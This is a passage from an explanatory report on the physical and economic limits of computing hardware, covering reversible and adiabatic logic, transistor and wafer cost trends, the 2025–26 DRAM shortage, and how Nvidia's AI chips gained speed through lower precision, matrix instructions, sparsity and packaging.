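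The paper estimates the energy used by the wires by multiplying their capacitance per length, their total length and the square of the voltage. Capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre for over a decade, and the paper allows for at most a tenfold reduction. It assumes 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire for each switch and a supply voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. At the midpoints, the wires use about four times as much energy as the transistors, so better transistors alone would not raise the ceiling much.

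To compare the ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it to 16-bit operations. They assumed that an operation's energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the room for improvement would exceed 800 times.

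A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. The efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate it would reach the ceiling about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s. Frank, writing around 2001, extended a faster trend and expected efficiency to level off shortly after 2035, but at the Landauer limit itself. He put that limit about a million times above the efficiency of the processors of his time. That is 20 doublings, which would take 54 years at one doubling every 2.7 years.

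The estimate covers only digital chips that store information as charge, keep memory separate from logic and throw away the energy of each switch.

### The heat of an atom-dense block

De Garis's apple-sized memory holds 10²⁴ bits. If a computer erased each of them a billion times a second at the Landauer limit, it would release

10²⁴ × 10⁹ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10¹² watts.

This is roughly the average output of all the world's power stations. It would vaporise a block of 10²⁴ silicon atoms in about a quarter of a microsecond, or about 260 clock cycles.

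Cooling limits how fast such a block could run. The H100 sheds 700 watts from 8.14 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. A silicon cube of 10²⁴ atoms is 3 centimetres wide and has a surface of 54 square centimetres, so with equally good cooling it could shed about 4,600 watts. That is enough power to erase each bit 1.6 times a second at the Landauer limit, or about once a week at a million times that energy per erasure, which is about the level of present chips.

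Heat is therefore a much weaker objection to using the block as a memory than as a computer. Holding a bit need not release any heat, and a memory changes only a tiny share of its bits at a time. Heat is a bigger problem for larger blocks, because heat output grows with volume while cooling grows with surface area. A cube ten times as wide must shed ten times as much heat through each square centimetre, and de Garis's asteroid would be far wider than such a cube.

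### Reversible computing

De Garis expected to avoid this limit with reversible computing. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines it as computing in which every output corresponds to exactly one input, so that no step loses information. An ordinary AND gate is not reversible. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs.

The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs.

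A long calculation built from such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would still release heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to avoid erasing them, which Works in Progress compares to a hiker retracing their steps. The computer calculates the answer, copies it, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its initial state except for the copy.

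Reversible gates save energy only if the circuit also moves its charge gently. In an ordinary chip, the full supply voltage appears across the transistor at once. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the voltage gradually over a time T, so that the voltage across the transistor stays small, and later lowers it so that the charge flows back into the supply. If R is the transistor's resistance, the heat from each charging falls from ½CV² to

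(RC/T) × CV².

A ramp 100 times as long as RC therefore releases a fiftieth of the usual heat.

Thornton explains why avoiding bit erasure already matters, even though present chips dissipate far more energy than the Landauer limit. An adiabatic circuit can return charge to the supply only along a path that depends on the data. If the circuit has lost the data, it has no such path and must dump the charge, which dissipates about as much energy as one switching operation in an ordinary chip. Erasing a bit therefore dissipates about a million times the Landauer limit.

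### What it costs in time and circuitry

The heat each operation gives off is inversely proportional to the time it takes. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British startup Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock rate cuts energy fourfold. This is true of power, because each operation uses half the energy and there are half as many operations a second. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed for half the power. Cutting the power tenfold for the same work takes ten times as many chips.

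The rule gives a rough speed for de Garis's block. If each bit change used a million times the Landauer limit at a billion changes a second, the block would release about 6 × 10¹⁴ times more heat than it could shed. Power falls with the square of the speed, so the block would have to run about 25 million times slower, at some 40 cycles a second. It would still do far more work than ordinary logic could in the same block, but it would lose the speed advantage over nerve cells that de Garis counted on.

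Even 40 cycles a second requires bits that leak very little power. Each of the 10²⁴ bits could release at most about 5 × 10⁻²¹ watts. By Ho and colleagues' figures, one low-leakage fin transistor leaks about 10⁻¹³ watts, nearly 30 million times that limit. Slowing a circuit increases the energy it leaks per operation, because leakage continues throughout the longer cycle, so every real circuit has a speed below which its total energy per operation rises again.

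Adiabatic designs also need considerable extra circuitry. Most carry each signal on two wires, one for the value and one for its opposite, and need several slowly varying supply voltages, called power-clocks, that rise and fall in sequence. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated one such design in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*. Its inverter has six transistors instead of the usual two, and its NAND gate has eight instead of four. In a circuit they simulated for comparing two 4-bit numbers, half of the 22 gates only delay signals until the right power-clock arrives.

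At 100 megahertz, a small fraction of a normal clock rate, the simplest gate in these simulations used up to 5.2 times less energy than its ordinary equivalent. A 2-bit multiplier used up to 4.9 times less, and the comparator up to 2.1 times less.

These gains hold only if every ordinary gate switches in every cycle. An adiabatic gate charges and discharges each cycle whether or not its value changes, but an ordinary gate uses almost no energy while its value stays the same. If ordinary gates switch in a tenth of the cycles, as Ho and colleagues assume, they use a tenth of the energy, and the adiabatic gates that had a 5.2-fold advantage use almost twice as much energy as the ordinary ones.

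The gains also exclude the energy the power-clock consumes. Łukowski and colleagues designed one that uses 1.3 milliwatts at 3 gigahertz and can drive about 1,000 simple gates without much distortion. That is about 0.4 femtojoules per gate per cycle, four times what one of those gates used at its fastest setting. Adiabatic logic therefore suits circuits that are always busy, such as those for repetitive arithmetic, and Thornton does not expect it in general-purpose processors.

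### Prototypes up to 2026

Engineers have known for decades how to build working reversible chips. Between 1996 and 1999, Frank and other students at MIT designed and tested several, including a small memory, an array of 400 one-bit processors and a complete 12-bit processor. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many worked as planned, but none became complex enough to sell.

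He mainly blames the coils in the power supply. A power-clock usually stores the returned energy in a coil, whose resistance turns part of it into heat. The share lost in each cycle is about 2π/Q, where Q is the coil's quality factor. At a Q of 20, the value in Łukowski's design, the coil loses 31% of its stored energy every cycle, however good the logic is. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting coils made from thin layers on the chip. He calculates that one layer is enough for a small chip that controls quantum bits inside a refrigerator, but an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds.

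Vaire instead put an ordinary power-clock on the same chip as the logic. In May 2025 the company claimed that early tests of its components showed it could halve the electricity for many computations, but nobody had independently verified the results (Kahn 2025, in Fortune). In August 2025 its test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the ratio of ordinary to actual energy use, the adder saved 29%, close to the Science News figure, and the capacitors saved 44%.

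Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had deliberately kept Ice River's circuits simple, with only adders and shift registers, and that a second chip would aim for competitive speed and size as well as energy recovery. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. In April 2026, Peddie still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.

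## The cost of a transistor

Adiabatic circuits save energy by using extra transistors, so their appeal depends partly on the cost of a transistor. For decades that cost fell by a fifth or more every year. Since about 2012 it has fallen much more slowly, if at all, and at the newest nodes it is probably rising. This change is harder to establish than the slowdown in density because chipmakers keep their costs and most of their prices secret.

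### From wafer price to transistor cost

Advanced factories process silicon in wafers 300 millimetres across. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, expresses the cost of a transistor as the cost of processing a given area of working silicon, multiplied by the area of one transistor. In terms of wafer price and density, this becomes

cost per transistor = W / (A × Y × D),

where W is the price of a wafer, A is its area (about 70,700 square millimetres), Y is the share of that area that ends up in working chips, and D is the transistor density. At a price of $17,500, a yield of 80% and a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre, a wafer holds 7.8 trillion usable transistors. They cost about $2.24 per billion.

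TSMC's A14 node has 23% more logic density than N2, so at equal yield its logic transistors are cheaper only if the wafer price rises by less than 23%. A 10% rise would cut the cost per transistor by 11% (1.10 ÷ 1.23 = 0.89), but a 50% rise would increase it by 22%. If yield fell from 80% to 70%, transistors would be cheaper only if the wafer price rose by less than 8%.

Yield, the share of chips that work, falls as chips get larger. If defects land at random, the share of chips without any is exp(−area × defects per unit area). With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 90% of 1-square-centimetre chips are free of defects, but only 45% of 8-square-centimetre chips, which are about the size of Nvidia's H100. Designers make some of the defective chips usable by switching off the faulty parts. Even so, a transistor on a large AI chip can cost much more than one on a phone chip from the same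 wafer.

Flamm uses the formula to explain the long decline. Until the mid-1990s a new node halved the area of a transistor every three years, while the cost of processing each square centimetre hardly rose. Together, these changes reduce the cost of a transistor by 21% a year. When nodes began to arrive every two years, the rate approached 30%. Processing costs stayed nearly flat because chipmakers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost over more chips. They last did so around 2002. The industry expected 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre node, but nobody had introduced them by 2020.

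### Whether the decline stopped at 28 nanometres

In *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, Or-Bach repeats a claim he first made in March 2014, that chipmakers could still double the number of transistors in a device after the 28-nanometre node, "but not at lower cost". He runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking transistors as an alternative to shrinking them. His evidence was a table in which the consultancy IBS predicted that logic would become more expensive with each generation of fin transistors.

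*Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) summarises a conference talk in which Greg Yeric of the processor designer ARM questioned that evidence. Yeric said that all the charts of rising costs came from a single IBS report, which relied on a model. He thought forecasters gave too much weight to early data from a new node and too little to later improvements in yield. In his own figures, the trend in cost per transistor still looked good for a chip made in 100 million copies, but was much flatter for one made in 300,000, because the cost of design and masks is spread over fewer copies.

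Intel also disputed the stall. Holt (2016), who ran Intel's manufacturing, acknowledged in *Moore's Law* that the cost of each square millimetre was rising faster than before, but argued that unusually large gains in density had made up for it. He gave no costs in dollars, but reported that the price of a transistor had fallen 60,000-fold between the 4004 and Intel's 14-nanometre chips. That is a fall of about 22% a year over 44 years, close to Flamm's rate, but such a long average would hardly show a slowdown in the last few years.

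Later evidence from companies that buy wafers supports Or-Bach. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google, which designs its own AI chips, told engineers that the cost of a transistor had stayed flat from one generation to the next since 28 nanometres. Or-Bach reported this in Semiconductor Digest. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the same data as showing a slight increase since 2012. *Cost of transistors*, a set of online notes, plots figures from a 2020 investor presentation by the chip designer Marvell, in which the cost also stops falling at 28 nanometres.

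Flamm reached a milder conclusion from market prices. He found that price declines had slowed markedly for memory chips, chips from contract manufacturers and Intel's processors. One study had found that Intel's quality-adjusted prices were still falling as fast as ever, but he judged this most likely a statistical artefact. Flamm's analysis is the most independent of these, and it supports a large slowdown but does not place the end at a particular node.

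### Prices at the newest nodes

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that in 2020 a wafer cost $9,346 at 7 nanometres and $16,988 at 5 nanometres. The same large chip would have cost $233 at 7 nanometres and $238 at 5. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, objected that CSET applied the same ratios of cost and profit to every node. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, after which a wafer costs less than half as much to make, and the company keeps much of the saving. Jones concluded that CSET's prices were too low for old nodes and too high for 5 nanometres. He sells a competing model, but his accounting point is sound, and it matters because the two chip costs are so close. If the 5-nanometre wafer cost 10% less than CSET estimated, the 5-nanometre chip would have been 8% cheaper than the 7-nanometre one.

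For the step from 5 to 3 nanometres, *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) put the price of an N3E wafer about 35% above that of an N5 wafer, partly on the basis of rumours. The densest logic gained 56% in density, which makes its transistors about 13% cheaper, but a typical chip gained only 30%, less than the rise in price. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses median wafer prices of $17,500 at 5 nanometres and $20,000 at 3 nanometres, a rise of only 14%. In July 2026 MarketBeat's *TSMC's Price Hikes Could Show Which AI Chip Stocks Have Real Pricing* put a 2-nanometre wafer at roughly $30,000, but MarketBeat is an investment site, which makes it the weakest of these sources.

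The table combines these prices with TSMC's density claims for a whole chip. For the first step, it uses the gain implied by CSET's figures.

| Step | Source of prices | Wafer price | Chip density | Cost per transistor at equal yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | CSET | +82% | +78% | +2% |
| N5 to N3E | Epoch AI | +14% | +30% | −12% |
| N5 to N3E | Patel and Ahmad | +35% | +30% | +4% |
| N3E to N2 | MarketBeat | +50% | +15% | +30% |

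If a wafer costs $17,500 at N5 and $30,000 at N2, a transistor on a typical chip costs about 15% more at N2. For logic alone, the cost per transistor is unchanged or falls by up to 6%. There is therefore good evidence that the decline in cost has stalled, but the sharp rise in the last row depends on one poorly documented price.

*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates a much larger increase for big AI chips, from about $5.40 per billion transistors at N5 to about $11 at A16. By TSMC's figures, A16 fits about 1.6 times as many transistors as N5 into the same chip area. At equal yield, the cost of a transistor would double only if a wafer cost more than three times as much. Bajarin's estimate must therefore also include lower yields or smaller gains in density. Bajarin is a consultant who sells the full model, and he says the direction of costs is more certain than their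 level.

Wafer prices can also rise while the node stays the same. Barchart's *Taiwan Semi Is Raising Wafer Manufacturing Prices* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC will charge 5 to 10% more from 2027, even for nodes as old as 28 nanometres. Customers who want more AI capacity than they had committed to buy would pay a further 10 to 15%. TSMC declined to comment. Since density doesn't change, the cost of a transistor rises by the same percentage. The increase partly reflects the cost of equipment and materials and partly TSMC's bargaining power, which a strong competitor could reduce.

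### Factories, firms and researchers

Judging by the $7 billion factory of 2016 and the $33 billion one of 2025, the price of a leading plant doubled about every four years, partly because plants got larger. For plants that process 50,000 wafers a month, Bajarin puts the cost at $16 billion for N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16. At that fixed size, investment per wafer rose by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9, slightly more than logic density did between N5 and N2.

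Announced totals are a poor guide to these costs. TSMC said it would spend about $17 billion on N5 plants in Taiwan that could process over 80,000 wafers a month, and $12 billion in Arizona for a capacity of 20,000 a month. Patel and Ahmad point out that the Arizona figure covers all spending until 2029, while the Taiwanese one covers only the initial construction and equipment. They attribute about 80% of that initial cost to equipment. Chipmakers used to reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment for the next node, according to Bajarin, but nanosheets and backside power make much of it obsolete.

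*Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (2015) put the cost of equipment and process development for the 22-nanometre node at over $10 billion, more than many chipmakers could afford. Well over a dozen companies made chips at the leading node around 2000, but by 2026 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel did. Epoch AI notes that analysts often credit TSMC alone with roughly 90% of advanced capacity. Concentration also makes costs harder to study. Flamm (2017) complained in a presentation that private data on chip prices was getting worse, probably because the industry had consolidated.

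The research effort behind each doubling has also grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It reports that doubling chip density required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If density kept doubling at the same pace, each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline in productivity as 6.8% a year, so the workforce had to double about every ten years to keep up the pace.

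Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, whereas a recent one adds billions, so it is unsurprising that a doubling now takes more people. This is a fair objection to the idea that researchers have become less inventive, but it does not change the number of researchers a doubling requires, which is what matters for forecasting density. That number has probably risen further, because logic density took about six years to double after 2020. Even with a constant workforce, a six-year doubling takes three times as much research work as a two-year doubling.

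### Nvidia and Intel on whether the law is dead

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead. A week later Intel, then led by Pat Gelsinger, said the law was "alive and well", Digital Trends reported in *Intel says Moore's Law is alive and well. Nvidia says it's dead*.

Huang said that chips would no longer deliver twice the performance at the same cost every year and a half, according to Windows Central's *Nvidia CEO declares Moore's Law dead following high-priced RTX 4090 launch*. Intel was referring to the number of transistors, which it aimed to raise to a trillion per package by 2030. It could do this by joining several chips together, whatever each transistor cost, so both statements could be true. Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, in effect accepted both. He expected six to eight more years of better transistors, but at a higher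 price, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Still Believes in Moore's Law, Unlike NVIDIA* (2022).

Each company had a commercial reason for its choice of definition. A reporter had asked Huang about the price of new graphics cards. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia CEO justifies GeForce RTX 40-series price hike with Moore's Law* lists the RTX 4080 at $900 to $1,200, up from $700 for its predecessor. Huang blamed more expensive wafers and, in HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead*, denied that TSMC was simply taking more profit. But wafers explain only part of the price. The RTX 4090 sold for $1,600 and has a main chip of about 600 square millimetres. CSET estimated that a chip of that size cost about $240, which is 15% of the card's price.

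Huang's argument also favoured Nvidia's main strength, chip design, because customers depend on better designs for progress if transistors no longer get cheaper. Intel, by contrast, makes its own chips and was trying to win other companies as customers for its factories, so it needed them to believe that its future nodes would be worth waiting for.

The evidence on the cost of a transistor favours Huang. His broader claim about performance at a given cost fits Nvidia's own products less well. Epoch AI calculates that the H100, released in 2022, performed 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, released in 2016.

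### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices rose far faster than wafer prices. The research firm TrendForce reported that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025. It forecast a further rise of 55 to 60% in the next quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). The two increases together would more than double the price in six months. Manufacturers had moved capacity to memory for servers and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside an AI processor. This left less capacity for phone and personal computer memory.

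By the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.04). A shift towards more expensive products may explain some of this, but manufacturing costs do not rise that much in a year, and most of the increase came from scarcity.

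Shortages can still take up much of a hardware budget. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending growing by half between the two years. If so, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% (1.5 × 0.32 ÷ 0.53 = 0.91).

Forecasters did not expect DRAM prices to fall soon. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast smaller price rises in each half of 2027, slowing to between zero and 5% a quarter by the end of the year. Even at the low end of each quarterly forecast, prices would be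 about 8% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

New factories or weaker demand could reverse most of the increase, as they did after earlier DRAM shortages. A smaller part would remain even in a glut of memory chips, because HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory. Bajarin explains that every layer added to a stack is another chance to lose the whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of working, only 78% of 12-layer stacks work (0.98¹²), and only 72% of 16-layer stacks. Better manufacturing can raise those percentages.

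## How AI chips improved while transistor shrinking slowed

Between 2012 and 2022, the peak speed of Nvidia's best AI chip rose about a thousandfold, doubling roughly every year. Transistor density grew far more slowly. Designers made up the difference by getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. This was possible because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and the network still works when those numbers are imprecise.

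### A thousandfold gain per chip

Bill Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, divided the gain into four factors:

- about 16 from storing numbers in fewer bits;
- about 12.5 from instructions that carry out many operations at once;
- about 2.5 from better manufacturing, from the 28-nanometre node to the 5-nanometre node;
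- about 2 from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero.

Together these make 16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000. The table gives the speeds behind the total.

| Nvidia chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Main new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 16-bit numbers |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | Matrix instructions |
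| Quadro 8000 | 2018 | 261 | 8-bit matrix instructions |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | Sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 8-bit floating-point numbers |

This is a vendor's favourable count. It covers inference, the running of a finished model, and compares each chip in its fastest format, which was 32-bit numbers in 2012 and 8-bit numbers in 2022. The vendor also assumes that sparsity always doubles the speed. Training usually requires more precise numbers than 8-bit. With 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, 250 times the speed of the K20X.

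Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) provides a partly independent check of Dally's total. Across 47 AI chips, speed with ordinary 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years, or about 20-fold in ten years. The H100 is about 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. Multiplying 20 by 30, and by 2 for sparsity, gives 1,200, so Dally's total is about right. However, Epoch AI's figures come from manufacturers' specifications, and real programs rarely reach those speeds.

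Dally's breakdown of the total gain is harder to confirm. He credits formats and instructions with a factor of 16 × 12.5 = 200, but they make the H100 only 30 times as fast as its own 32-bit arithmetic. That 32-bit arithmetic is about 17 times as fast as the K20X's, far more than the factor of 2.5 he credits to manufacturing. Smaller transistors gave designers room for extra arithmetic units, so the added speed can be credited to either manufacturing or design. Shrinking therefore probably contributed more than the factor of 2.5 suggests.

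The H100's gain over the A100 was smaller in actual training runs than in the specifications. Dally reported that in the MLPerf industry benchmark, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been two and a half years earlier. But better software had meanwhile made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. The new chip therefore accounted for a factor of about 2.7, compared with 3.2 in the table.

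### Fewer bits per number

A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding up the results. Two 8-bit numbers produce 64 small products, while two 32-bit numbers produce 1,024, so a multiplier for numbers with a quarter of the digits needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry. An adder handles each pair of digits once, so it shrinks only in proportion to the number of digits. Dally's figures for an older 45-nanometre process show the difference.

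| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 | 36 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 | 137 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 | 282 |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 | 7,700 |

A floating-point number, like a number in scientific notation, has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a string of significant digits. To multiply two of them, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies only the significant digits. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant digits and the 16-bit format 11, each including one that is not stored. The square of 24/11 is 4.8, close to the 4.7-fold difference in area in the table.

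A whole chip gains less from using fewer bits per number than its multipliers do, because its memories and wires shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but the average gain at the low end has been smaller. In the 2023 data, chips with special circuits for matrices ran 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with ordinary 32-bit ones, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit numbers, so going from 8 bits to 4 added only about 40%.

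Each bit removed also makes the numbers less accurate. Suppose a chip stores numbers in B bits, spaced evenly between −s and s, and replaces anything beyond that range with the nearest end. The average squared error is

(4⁻ᴮ/3) × s² × P + C,

where P is the share of numbers inside the range and C is the error from cutting off the rest. A wider range reduces C but spaces the values further apart. Dally described a method for choosing the s that gives the smallest total. For a fixed range, removing one bit doubles the typical rounding error, so going from 8 bits to 4 increases it 16-fold.

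Designers can reduce the rounding error of low-precision numbers by spacing the values differently. With whole numbers from 1 to 15, the worst error is 33%, when 1.5 is rounded to 1 or 2. If each value is instead a fixed multiple of the one before, the worst error with 4 bits is about 9%. This logarithmic format also makes multiplication easier, because the circuit only has to add exponents, but it makes addition harder.

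Another method, which Dally's group calls VS-Quant, gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale. A group of small numbers can then use all the available values instead of sharing a range with much larger ones. An 8-bit scale shared by 16 numbers adds only half a bit per number. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also gives small groups their own scales.

### One instruction for many operations

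Before a processor can add two numbers, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. In a general-purpose processor, this work takes almost all the energy. In Dally's example, an instruction uses 250 picojoules, of which the 16-bit addition itself uses 0.032 picojoules, or about 0.01%.

A graphics processor has simpler control circuits, which use about 30 picojoules per instruction in Dally's example. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is still 95% of the total. If one instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds up the products, the arithmetic uses 6 picojoules and the overhead falls to 83%.

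The V100 introduced a much larger instruction, which multiplies two 4×4 matrices. Each of the 16 entries in the result requires four multiplications, so the instruction performs 64 multiplications and the accompanying additions. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, and the overhead of 30 picojoules is now about a fifth of the total. Each multiplication and its addition therefore use (110 + 30) ÷ 64 ≈ 2.2 picojoules instead of 31.5, a 14-fold reduction, which is close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

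The saving applies only to programs that multiply matrices. A word processor or web server would gain almost nothing, which is why Brooks objected to putting graphics processors on the same chart as general-purpose computers.

### When skipping zeros helps

Many of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. To do this, which is called pruning, engineers remove the smallest weights and usually train the network further so that the others can compensate.

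Zeros in random places are hard for a chip to exploit because it has to find the remaining weights, match each with the right input and keep all its multipliers busy. An 8-bit multiplication uses so few resources that this extra work can outweigh the savings from skipping it. The A100 and H100 therefore require a regular pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two with a short label for each one's position, and does half the multiplications.

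The saving in memory is smaller than the saving in arithmetic. With 2-bit labels, four 8-bit weights take up 20 bits instead of 32. Four 4-bit weights take up 12 bits instead of 16, a saving of only a quarter. The method does not help a network whose weights do not fit the pattern, so Epoch AI compares chips without sparsity. Dally listed two ways to go further: skipping zeros in the data that pass through a network, and removing more than half of the weights.

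### Larger packages and stacked memory

A lithography machine can print a chip of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, and the H100, at 814, is close to that limit. To use more silicon, designers put several chips in one package and connect them through a base with very fine wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, joins two large processor chips this way.

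The effect is visible in Dally's later figures. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) summarises a talk at the National University of Singapore in which he put the gain at 5,000-fold in 12 years, five times the gain he gave in 2023, and added multi-chip packages to his list of causes. Halving the bits per number from 8 to 4 would account for a factor of about two, and putting two processors in a package for another two, which leaves a factor of only about 1.25 for all other improvements to each chip.

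TSMC plans to enlarge its packages from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable chip (about 4,700 square millimetres) to 14 times (about 12,000) by 2028, making room for many more processors and memory stacks. But a larger package does not make a transistor cheaper or more efficient. A package with twice as much silicon costs roughly twice as much and produces roughly twice as much heat, so comparing speeds per package exaggerates progress.

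The main benefit of putting the processor and memory in one package is that the connections between them are short. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits within millimetres of the processor, and each stack of memory chips exchanges data over about a thousand wires. Memory on a separate circuit board has far fewer wires, and each signal takes more energy because it travels further. Epoch AI describes HBM as the most expensive part of an AI chip.

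### When memory and links set the speed

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the speed of 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, doubled every 4.1 years. At these rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth only 5.4-fold. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall.

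When one H100 runs a language model, it can spend far more time reading memory than doing arithmetic. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read every weight once to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Reading the weights at the H100's 3.3 terabytes a second takes about 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only about 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would barely reduce the time per token.

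Operators avoid this waste by answering many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. In this example, they would need about 300 simultaneous requests to keep the arithmetic units busy. However, the chip must also store separate intermediate results for each request's text so far, and for long texts these can fill the memory before there are 300 requests.

The best balance between arithmetic and memory therefore depends on the task. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, differ widely in how much arithmetic they do for each byte of memory they read or store. It argues for combining several kinds of hardware in one system and cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX, an inference chip, as an early example.

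Reading memory also takes far more energy than arithmetic. By Dally's figures, fetching a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic units, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from ordinary DRAM. Fetching from DRAM takes over 170 times the energy of multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Designers therefore try to use each number many times before replacing it. Formats with fewer bits also help, since a 4-bit weight takes half as long to read as an 8-bit one.

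Links between chips matter once a model no longer fits in one chip's memory. Dally said that one copy of GPT-4's weights required 20 graphics processors. Engineers can divide each matrix among several chips, which must then exchange results at every layer. They can also give each chip different layers, which requires less communication but makes later chips wait for earlier ones.

These links are slower than memory, and they get slower with distance. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the others in its server, which is about a quarter of its memory bandwidth and seven times the rate of the standard connection between a processor and its accessories. With H100s in other servers, it can exchange only about 50 gigabytes a second. Engineers therefore keep the parts of a calculation that exchange the most data inside one server. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that training achieves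 between 20% and 70% of peak speed.

Speed in operations per second can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Dividing the first by the second removes that growth and shows that the capacity to run agents per unit of 8-bit computing grew about 1.8-fold.

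### Price-performance

A thousandfold gain per chip is a much smaller gain per dollar, because the chips also became far more expensive. Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and about every 2.1 years for the processors that AI researchers typically used. Both rates are much slower than "Huang's law", a name for the rapid gains of Nvidia's chips.

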